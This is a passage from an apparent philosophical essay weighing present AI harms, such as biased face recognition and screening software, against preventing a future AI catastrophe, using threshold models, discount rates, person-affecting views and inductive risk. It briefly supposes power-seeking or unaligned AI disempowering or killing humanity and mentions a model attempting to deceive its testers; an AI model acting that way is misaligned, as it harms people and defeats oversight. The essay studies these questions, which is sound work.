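Something like this happened in the 2023 study, where Jhrosenberg and colleagues report that both groups thought AI would very probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. Dividing each group's median forecast of catastrophe by its median for capability gives roughly a 0.13% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives for the sceptics, and about 23% for the concerned group. This is only a rough guide, because the median of a ratio need not be the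 ratio of the medians. However, the groups disagreed about when AI would far exceed human ability in all relevant domains, and some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage.

This limits how much news about AI progress can change a ranking. If a sceptic already gives the capability a 90% chance of arriving, then learns that it certainly will and changes nothing else, her overall estimate rises from 0.12% to about 0.13%, still far below the illustrative threshold of 1.25%. The same news would multiply the estimate by a hundred for someone who had given the capability only a 1% chance. Whether a capability claim could change someone's ranking therefore depends on what they already believe about the other parts of the estimate.

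The parts also affect one another. Faster progress might leave people less time to prepare, which would raise the probability that prevention fails. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns that people who estimate such a chain step by step may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. He adds that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. Using very few steps can make the estimate too high by hiding how many things must go wrong. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 had risen above 10% by May 2022.

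A breakdown can also introduce a value judgement into *p*. In Carlsmith's argument, as set out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the final premise is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. This premise concerns how bad the outcome would be, so two people who disagree about it will report different probabilities of "existential catastrophe" even when they expect the same events. It would be clearer for them to forecast disempowerment and record their disagreement in *H* or *w*.

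### How much the money would change

The number *r* can matter as much as *p*, though it gets less attention. Suppose the grant removes one part in 10 million of the risk instead of one part in 100,000. The threshold at *w* = 1 is then 125%, which no probability can reach, so present harms would come first even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. Someone who expects very capable AI soon but sees no way to influence what it will do is in this position. A pessimist can reach the same ranking. If she thinks the catastrophe is 95% likely because almost nothing would help, then by her estimate the grant saves only 760 lives on average.

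Nobody has a reliable estimate of *r*. In his simulations, Jones allows the share of the removable risk that spending a year's national income would eliminate to be anything from 0% to 99%, a range that reflects almost complete ignorance. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the best amount to spend would be zero. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to picture a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about our own. They find it plausible that their programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, and they think one in two hundred is a better estimate. Their figure rests on judgement rather than measurement, and it covers the whole programme, of which AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion, so we can infer little from it about AI alone.

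A recent expert survey on AI risks provides weak evidence about *r*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk for the period 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts judged each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. On average, they thought such efforts would reduce the chance of catastrophe caused by dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and the chance of catastrophe caused by competition between developers or states from 16.6% to 7%.

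That looks like a very large *r*, but the experts did not estimate what these efforts would cost, and they may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also note that risks with higher initial estimates have more room to fall, and that with their design they cannot separate this effect from a belief that those risks are easier to reduce. We also cannot use the 21.5% as *p* in the example above, where the catastrophe kills everybody, because this study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. If *H* were one million deaths, a grant that removed one part in 100,000 of the risk would save at most ten people.

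Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. In the model's terms, this ranks risks by *p* × *H*. The ranking is a sensible way to choose which problems to examine, but using it to divide spending ignores *r*, so most of the money could go to a huge danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

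### When the two aims do not compete

The official had to choose because she had a single grant, but in practice money for the two purposes may come from different sources. An article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) about Jones's work describes spending on existential safety as money diverted from the AI race. If a laboratory paid for safety research by training fewer models, nobody working on biased lending software would lose funding. In other cases, the strongest competing use of the money may be unrelated to AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about existential risk from AI may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. A lower *p* weakens the case for preventing an AI catastrophe, but does not by itself show that present AI harms should get the money.

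In the model, every grant is also equally useful, but in practice the best opportunities are usually funded first. If returns diminish, each grant has to be decided separately. At *w* = 1, the forecaster at 0.12% begins by funding work on present harms, but she should switch to prevention once the best remaining project on present harms would save fewer than 96 people. The forecaster at 20% begins with prevention and should switch to present harms once another grant would remove less than a sixteenth as much risk as the first one did. Each may end up funding both kinds of work, and they could disagree about the proportions without either thinking the other's cause worthless.

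A more effective remedy can justify spending less on a problem. In Jones's model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income if spending a year's income would remove 50% of the removable risk, but 12.5% if it would remove 80%, because less money then removes more of the risk.

Diminishing returns are also a reason to compare individual projects rather than whole categories. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a research community which restricts itself to catastrophic harms from future systems ranks projects on present harms lower whatever their merits, and so is likely to reduce less harm overall. A community that funded only work on present harms would make the same mistake with projects on future harms.

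Some projects reduce both kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues note that the same AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model can lower several risks at once. Suppose such a project would save 600 lives now and reduce the future risk by half as much as the prevention grant would. At *w* = 1, the forecaster at 0.12% values it at 648 lives, compared with 1,000 for her favourite project and 96 for the prevention grant. The forecaster at 20% values it at 8,600 lives, compared with 16,000 for the prevention grant and 1,000 for the other project. Both forecasters prefer their own favourite to this project, but they would much rather fund it than the other's favourite.

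A project's smaller benefits are sometimes enough to justify it. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures they propose would be worth the cost even if they only affected outbreaks about as damaging as COVID-19. An official who accepts this can fund the measures without settling how likely a far worse pandemic is.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out an argument that takes this idea much further. According to this argument, AI can pose an existential risk only because of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk. We already have independent reasons to reduce them, as people in technology ethics try to do, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. The earlier steps don't fully support this conclusion. Reducing one necessary condition of a danger helps,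 but the remaining danger may still be large, and work aimed directly at it may still remove more of it per dollar. The argument succeeds only if *r* for direct work is low, which is an empirical claim.

### Harms that cannot be traded

Some people will object to the model itself. Suppose a police force arrests people on the word of a face recognition system that it knows to be unreliable. On one common view, the force violates the rights of the people it wrongly arrests, and its duty to stop is no weaker if the same money might save more lives in expectation elsewhere. No value of *w* expresses this. A very small weight would give the right answer in one case, but a large enough *p*, *r* or *H* would reverse it, and a right is supposed to hold regardless of such sums. If this is correct, the model describes only moral views on which people may add harms together and weigh them against each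 other.

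## Moral reasons for putting present harms first

One moral reason to deal with present harms first is a right that holds regardless of how the total harms and benefits compare. People give several other reasons, and the strength of each depends on when the future harm would occur and who would suffer it. For example, a reason to help today's victims before people in the twenty-third century may not justify neglecting a disaster that could happen in 2031.

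Three cases show the differences. In each, an official can use a grant either to help people whom AI systems are harming now or to reduce the chance of a future harm.

- In the five-year case, AI may cause a catastrophe by 2031 that would kill people now alive.
- In the 200-year case, AI may cause a catastrophe of the same size, but not until about 2226.
- In the same-group case, more capable systems may shut people out of housing and medical care in about 15 years, and the victims would belong to the communities that today's systems already misjudge.

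### Giving less weight to what comes later

Pure time preference means giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. Economists include it in the discount rate, the annual rate at which they shrink the value of future benefits. The usual formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, whereas in the threshold model it was the share of a risk that a grant removes. Pure time preference is *δ*, *g* is the rate at which people's consumption grows, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

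*δ* is a value judgement about how much less a harm matters because it comes later, whereas *g* is an empirical forecast of how fast people will get richer. *η* is partly empirical and partly moral. Researchers can study how much satisfaction richer people get from extra money, but they can't determine by research how much it matters that a benefit goes to someone poorer.

A single discount rate hides these differences. The rate is 4% if *δ* = 0, *η* = 2 and *g* = 2%, and also if *δ* = 3%, *η* = 1 and *g* = 1%. An official who sets *δ* at zero thinks a death in 2100 matters as much as a death today, while one who sets it at 3% thinks the later death matters about a ninth as much, yet both would use the same discount rate.

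In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje asked more than 200 experts for their preferred long-term discount rate and its components. The most common answer for *δ* was zero and the median was 0.5% a year, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 1.1%. The experts agreed more on the total rate, with more than three quarters finding 2% acceptable. Most did not reach their rate by putting their own numbers into Ramsey's formula, so the formula captures only part of how they think.

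Even *δ* can contain a forecast. The Stern Review (2006), a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, set it at 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefits. Claims about AI capability can also affect *g*. Someone who expects AI to make the economy grow much faster expects future people to be much richer, so she should give less weight to an extra dollar for them. But being rich does not make it less bad to be killed, so *δ* is the term that matters most for a catastrophe.

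| Delay before the harm | Weight it keeps at *δ* = 3% | Weight it keeps at *δ* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 99.5% |
| 15 years | 64% | 98.5% |
| 100 years | 5% | 90% |
| 200 years | 0.3% | 82% |

In the threshold model's example, a catastrophe had to be at least 1.25% likely to take priority over present harms. A time preference of 3% a year raises this threshold to about 1.45% if the catastrophe would come in five years. If it would come in 200 years, the threshold exceeds 400%, so even a certain catastrophe would not take priority. People who disagree about *δ* therefore need a forecast to know whether their moral disagreement matters, because it makes little difference if dangerous capability comes soon and a great deal if it comes late.

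Many philosophers think *δ* should be zero. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The long delay seems a poor excuse for the injury. But governments answer to citizens who prefer benefits sooner, and Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies discount at between 2% and 7% a year, partly for this reason. Still, impatience for one's own pleasures is not obviously a reason to care less about someone else's death.

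### People who exist and people who might

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Parfit tested this idea by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought that killing the last 1% made by far the greater difference, because it would also prevent every later generation. On a person-affecting view, however, people who never exist lose nothing, and extinction is terrible because of what it does to those who die.

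It matters a good deal whether a person-affecting view counts only people alive today. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, points out that some such views also count people who will exist whatever we do. Suppose someone plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer. If only people alive now count, the bomb harms nobody who matters, but if people who will exist anyway also count, it harms everyone it eventually kills.

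In the five-year case this makes almost no difference, because nearly all the victims are already alive, so neither version of the view is a reason to put present harms first. In the 200-year case, someone who counts only people now alive can ignore the catastrophe, since they will all have died of other causes by then (unless medicine improves enormously). Someone who also counts people who will exist anyway must include the deaths in 2226, but not the later generations who would have been born without the catastrophe.

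Parfit showed why "will exist anyway" is a difficult phrase. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so anything that changes when couples meet or conceive also changes who is born. He asked how many of us could truly say we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. A major policy on AI could have the same effect over 200 years. If so, hardly anyone alive in 2226 would have been born under a different policy, so the people whom the catastrophe kills cannot say that a different policy would have been better for them. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject strict person-affecting views, because the same reasoning would excuse the person who planted the bomb, as long as planting it changed who was born.

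In the same-group case, most of the people who would be harmed in the future are alive now and may be among those already being harmed, so the view gives little reason to prefer one use of the grant to the other.

### The worst off

Another moral reason is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bristow and colleagues associated this value with the AI ethics side of the debate, and it applies to many present harms. For example, a tenant rejected by faulty screening software is often poor already, so an hour of an official's time may matter more to her than to most people.

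This reason does not depend on when a harm occurs, so whether it favours present harms depends on who the worst off are. In the five-year case, the catastrophe would kill everyone, including poor people and small children. The children would have had far less life than a middle-aged tenant who loses a flat. An official who judges how well off people are by their whole lives may conclude that the worst off are among the catastrophe's victims. If she looks only at how people are doing today, she is more likely to choose the tenant.

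In the 200-year case, she needs a forecast of living standards. If people in 2226 are much richer and healthier than we are until the catastrophe strikes, some of them will have had better lives than many people have now, and giving priority to the worst off favours helping today's poor. If she expects a miserable future, the same priority favours preventing the catastrophe. It may also favour prevention in the same-group case, because people who have already suffered one wrong and then lose access to medical care could be worse off in 15 years than they are today.

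### Victims with names

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to prolong the life of one six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but barely react when told that a few more patients will die because hospitals are underfunded. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, but some philosophers think it reflects a real moral difference. The girl can say that she will die without help, whereas each person who might one day need the hospital can complain only of a slightly higher risk.

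The usual objection to favouring identified victims is that they differ from unidentified ones only in what we know about them. Suppose an official can either cure one named patient or vaccinate 1,000 people, each of whom otherwise has a separate 1-in-500 chance of dying. About two of them will die without the vaccine. Their deaths will be just as bad as the patient's, and we will know who they were once they have died.

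If named victims do have a stronger claim, that supports only some of the work on present AI harms, because this work often protects statistical victims. It favours compensating a man whom the police have already arrested because of a faulty match. But a rule that stops police from relying on such matches mostly protects people who would otherwise be arrested next year, and nobody knows who they are.

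If the catastrophe in the five-year case would kill everyone, we could list its victims today, but we don't know whether it will happen. So a defender of the girl's stronger claim has to say whether its strength comes from our knowing who she is or from the near-certainty of her death. If it comes from knowing who she is, the claims of everyone now alive are just as strong in the five-year case. If it comes from the near-certainty of her death, the reason is about small chances and needs separate treatment.

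### Justice and repair

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. This empirical finding can support a moral argument, because the companies could have tested the systems on darker-skinned women before selling them.

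In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors insisted that AI harms follow from the acts of people and corporations, and they wanted regulation to hold those who build and deploy such systems accountable. Buolamwini's word "excoded" similarly describes something that institutions do to people. Together the two texts suggest a theory of repair, though neither sets one out. Someone who has wronged another person owes that person something, and doing more good elsewhere does not remove the obligation. A driver who injures a cyclist may not send the cyclist's compensation to a malaria charity instead, even if the money would save more lives there.

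The duty of redress depends less on forecasts than any other moral reason for putting present harms first. If people lost their homes because of a company's careless software, the company owes them redress whether dangerous AI arrives in five years, in 200 or never. Arguing about capability therefore doesn't answer someone who holds this view.

The argument from repair has two limits. Only those who did the wrong owe repair, including a state that allowed it, so a foundation that has wronged nobody does not. The duty is also limited in size, and a company that has compensated its victims and repaired its software still has to decide what to do with the rest of its money. When present and future harms fall on the same group, there are reasons of justice on both sides, because a person who has wronged a community should make amends and also avoid wronging it again. Sometimes she can help the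 people she has harmed most by preventing a worse harm that is still coming.

In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, Karpf makes the related complaint that focusing on the category of existential risk gives people an excuse to ignore wealth inequality, racism and sexism, none of which threatens to end humanity. Whether it has that effect is an empirical question, but the complaint matters only if we have an obligation to address those injustices that is no weaker because they don't threaten extinction.

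### Small chances spread over many people

Suppose a man is lying unconscious on a railway line, and a bystander can save him only by stopping a train and making all its passengers late. It seems wrong to let him die however many passengers there are, even though enough delays might add up to more harm than one death. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this case to motivate limits on aggregation, the adding up of many people's claims. No passenger would lose nearly as much as the man, and nobody experiences the sum of the delays.

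Some philosophers conclude that we should only compare people's claims one by one. Others allow claims to add up when each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest one. On their view, saving ten people from quadriplegia might come before saving one person from death, but preventing headaches could not, however many people were spared them.

Curran applies this to a choice about AI. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that chance. On average the research saves 50 lives, so it is the better choice if we only add up expected lives. But each patient will die without the treatment, whereas each citizen can complain only of an extra one-in-two-million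 chance of death.

Curran tests whether such small claims are relevant by asking what people may refuse to do for one another. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Most of us think he must cross anyway. Curran argues that if Harry may not let the child die to avoid a tiny risk to himself, then a claim to be spared such a risk, however many people have it, cannot compete with a claim to be saved from death.

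If the risks were independent, Arthur could defend his donation by pointing to who will actually die, rather than to how the risk is spread beforehand. With 100 million separate one-in-a-million risks, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, so he could tell the patients that he had saved 50 others. But this catastrophe kills everyone or nobody, so Arthur can be almost certain that his donation will save no one.

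Another solution is to decide which claims are relevant before considering their probability. The citizens' claims would then count, because they would lose their lives, just as the patients would. Curran objects with the example of a flight path that would save vast numbers of travellers time but create a minute risk of a plane falling on a remote island's only inhabitant. Hardly anybody would accept that no amount of saved time could justify this flight path, but that would follow if we ignored probability when deciding which claims are relevant, because delays are not relevant to a death.

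Her argument counts against preventing near-term catastrophes as well as distant ones. The citizens in her example are alive, and the catastrophe would happen in their lifetimes. The initial probability of the catastrophe also matters little, because the citizens' claims are weak due to how little the donation changes the risk. In the threshold model, even the forecaster who gave the catastrophe a 20% chance thought the grant would lower each person's chance of dying by only two in a million.

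A larger reduction in risk would change the verdict. If a grant cut the risk from 20% to 10%, each person could claim to be spared a one-in-ten chance of death, and Harry could reasonably refuse to run that risk for a stranger. Someone who limits aggregation doesn't need to sum expected lives, but she still has to estimate how much prevention would reduce the risk.

She must also decide whether to assess each grant or the whole programme. Ten thousand grants like the one in the threshold model would, if their effects added up, lower everyone's chance of death by two percentage points, and many people would allow Harry to refuse a 2% risk. It would be strange if funding the whole programme were permissible but funding any single part of it were wrong.

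Curran acknowledges that her reasoning would also rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters. She still finds it plausible both that we must save the man on the track and that we may guard against catastrophes, but she suspects that no moral theory can consistently imply both.

### The reasons compared

The table records whether each reason still favours present harms when the alternative is to prevent the future harm.

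| Reason | Catastrophe within 5 years | Catastrophe in 200 years | Harm to the same group in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference of 3% | Barely | Yes, very strongly | Somewhat |
| Only people alive now count | No | Yes | Slightly, as some victims are not yet born |
| People who will exist anyway also count | No | Only against the value of later generations, unless policies change who is born | No |
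| Priority to the worst off | Only if today's victims are worse off than the people it would kill | Only if people then will be better off | Not if the group's position will get worse |
| Stronger claims of named victims | Yes, if certainty of harm is what counts | Yes | Yes, for members who have already suffered harm |
| Justice and repair | Yes, for whoever did the wrong, until they have paid the debt | Yes, with the same limit | Partly, as it also favours preventing a repeat |
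| Limits on aggregation | Yes, if the grant lowers each person's risk only slightly | Yes, on the same condition | Not if the harm is likely and the grant would prevent much of it |

The reasons that concern time and future people lose most of their force if the catastrophe is close, so anyone who relies on them has to ask when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The reasons based on repair and on limits to aggregation don't depend on that date. This helps explain why a new forecast may persuade one person who puts present harms first but not another.

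### Worrying about catastrophe without longtermism

Longtermists consider extinction far worse than its death toll alone, because it would also prevent future people from living. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that concern about AI catastrophe doesn't depend on this view, though critics often treat it as if it did. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander, 2022), he cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He sees no need to appeal to distant descendants, because on such dates unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) might kill "you and everyone you know".

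Alexander looks for a choice on which longtermists and others would disagree. Suppose we could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that had a 1% chance of killing 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives. Someone who ignores future generations would be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander admits he had to invent an unrealistic option to make the two equal, and he expects such conflicts to be rare in practice.

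Shulman and Thornley also argue for preventing catastrophes without relying on longtermism. Starting from Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI estimate contributes the most to this figure, and they describe it as the most speculative.

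They also think longtermism would justify too much. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, which voters would not accept.

Lewis had already done a rougher calculation in 2018. He estimated that if everyone alive died at that time, 7.6 billion people would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk. After allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he put the average cost of saving a year of life at about $9,200. This is more than the best global health charities spend to save a year of life, but less than rich countries spend through much of their health care. Lewis compared preventing extinction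 with medicine, not with work on present AI harms, so we can't tell from his estimate whether preventing extinction or reducing present AI harms should come first.

Lewis adds that anyone who thinks the risk, or our ability to reduce it, is ten times smaller will get a cost ten times larger, and that most of the disagreement would then be empirical. Conversely, if the risk of extinction this century were 20% and everything else stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $460 per year of life. A person-affecting view is therefore not enough to determine whether preventing extinction is a poor use of money or an excellent one.

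### What the reply from justice and aggregation leaves standing

These calculations all add up small changes in risk across very large numbers of people. Someone who accepts Curran's argument can therefore agree with every figure and still help the ten patients. Someone with a duty of repair can likewise agree that prevention would save more lives but deny that this releases her from the duty. Because both replies apply even when all the potential victims are already alive, they are stronger than the complaint that longtermists care too much about people who don't exist.

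The reply from aggregation is weaker when the people who benefit also pay. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $1,200 for each American and lower each one's chance of dying over the decade by at least 0.055 percentage points. Even at the lowest value of a life they consider and a 7% discount rate, that reduction is worth about $1,960 per person. The programme can then be a good bargain for the average citizen without adding up benefits across people, though not necessarily for every citizen, since people differ in what they can afford. If the money comes instead from a fund for people who will otherwise certainly lose their homes or their lives, the reply applies again.

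A company that exposes the public to a serious risk of death for its own profit may wrong people even if no one dies, just as a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he happens to miss. If AI developers impose such a risk, stopping them is also a matter of justice. Unlike the argument for repairing past wrongs, this one depends on a forecast of how large the risk is.

### When concern for people alive today favours faster AI

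People who care only about existing people may also want very capable AI to arrive sooner, because it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them. William MacAskill, a philosopher who defends longtermism, warned in a comment under Alexander's post that advocates might persuade people to take AI seriously without persuading them to care about future generations. Those people may then decide that the benefits to themselves are enormous and the danger comparatively small, and try to speed AI up.

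Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only people now alive count. Bostrom is better known for stressing how much humanity would lose if future generations never existed, but he sets them aside here. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, then launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching when

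(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the forecast of what AI would do for medicine. If success would give people 60 years instead of 40, the acceptable risk falls to 33%. If it would add only one year, the risk would have to be below 2.4%. A person whose forecast changed could move from wanting an immediate launch to wanting a ban while keeping the same values.

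The choice in this simple model is between now and never. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results for a launch that would at first have a 50% chance of killing everyone:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay with no time preference | Best delay with a time preference of 3% |
|---|---|---|
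| 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Here pure time preference favours more caution, because it discounts the value of living for centuries much more than the badness of dying soon. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would also be much better than life now, because waiting then postpones the improvement. Priority to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. So two values that people use to defend putting present harms first can support opposite conclusions about how fast to build AI.

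In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole exercise. He complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and measures what is good for people mainly by the length and quality of their lives. He guesses that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to show this, but Bostrom's models would give poor advice to people with such preferences. Bostrom says that factors outside his models would matter to an overall judgement.

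Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Even if a better forecast made the launch look good for everyone, that agreement would still be needed, just as a surgeon needs consent from a patient with heart disease even when risky surgery is in the patient's interest.

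## How much evidence a future danger needs before it counts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress opposed it in an open letter to the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements. Both express a standard of evidence, a view about how well supported a claim must be before one acts on it. They don't rank present victims above future ones or say that catastrophe is unlikely.

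People also use such standards against work on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford, who saw no need for action on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. So anyone who cites evidence as the reason to put present harms first has to show that those harms meet the standard too.

Part of such a standard is epistemic: it concerns what we are justified in believing. How strongly observations support a forecast doesn't depend on whether we would welcome the outcome. But knowing how strong the support is doesn't settle how much is enough to justify passing a law. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether settling that requires a value judgement.

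### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that it does. He did not rely on the familiar points that scientists have biases and choose their topics partly for moral reasons, because defenders of value-free science can reply that such influences are no part of scientific method. His argument is about the method itself:

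1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

For example, a scientist should be very sure before she declares that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but she can pass a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they test at the 5% level and accept a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when none exists. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question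 in that form.

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm each error does. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) argued that scientists face this risk well before they accept a conclusion. In one example, from research on the pollutant dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Reading a doubtful slide as cancerous raises the chance of needless regulation, and reading it as healthy raises the chance that people will fall ill. Someone testing an AI model faces a similar choice when she has to record a strange answer as either an attempt to deceive or a mistake.

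In *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (Douglas, 2009), the introduction to her book, Douglas repeats that there is always a gap between evidence and theory. Later in the book, she argues that values can help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient despite that gap, but can't take the place of evidence. So it is legitimate to argue that we should take precautions against extinction on weaker evidence because it would be terrible. It isn't legitimate to argue that extinction must be likely because it would be terrible, or that the danger must be imaginary because talk of extinction helps technology companies.

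### A formula for the bar

If we can put numbers on the two kinds of error, a simple formula follows. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. *F* is the cost of a false alarm, when a government takes precautions against a danger that does not exist, and *M* is the cost of a missed danger. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

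*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, then *F* = 1 and *M* = 999, and the bar is 0.1%. If the two errors were equally bad, it would be 50%. (The threshold in the earlier budget example compared two uses of one grant, whereas this one compares acting on a danger with ignoring it.)

Both *F* and *M* combine a forecast with a value judgement, because someone has to predict what each error would cause and decide how bad that would be. The formula also assumes that acting removes all of the danger. If precautions would prevent only 1% of the damage, we replace *M* with 9.99, and the bar rises from 0.1% to about 9%. So a person may ask for much stronger evidence just because she doubts the proposed remedy would work.

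### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. A scientist who always applied the stricter standard would give the veterinarian the wrong answer. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead tell both the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide what to do.

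The same reasoning applies to AI. Whether there is enough evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what somebody proposes to do about it. Here *M* is 999 throughout, and the costs of a false alarm are invented:

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm, *F* | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report dangerous incidents | 1 | 0.1% |
| Developers must delay each large new model by a year | 111 | 10% |
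| Governments stop all work on more capable models | 999 | 50% |

With these numbers, someone who thinks the probability is 3% should support the reporting rule and oppose the other two measures. She doesn't need to decide whether the danger is "real" or "speculative".

Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%, and that accepting any hypothesis involves a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for instance, present Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

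Rudner's answer seems weak as an account of a scientist's private reasoning, because a person can be 3% confident of something without accepting any further claim about her confidence. It is stronger as an account of giving advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning is flawed, but repairs it for scientists who advise policymakers. Suppose an adviser has to use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and her estimate is about 66%. She must choose a word, and she can foresee what officials will do if she chooses the wrong one.

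The philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free advice differently, arguing that scientists can hedge their statements until nobody could reasonably doubt them. They can write "we cannot narrow the probability down further than 0.1% to 20%" instead of "the probability is 3%". They can then assert the hedged statement without weighing the consequences of being wrong, just as people assert everyday facts without consulting their values.

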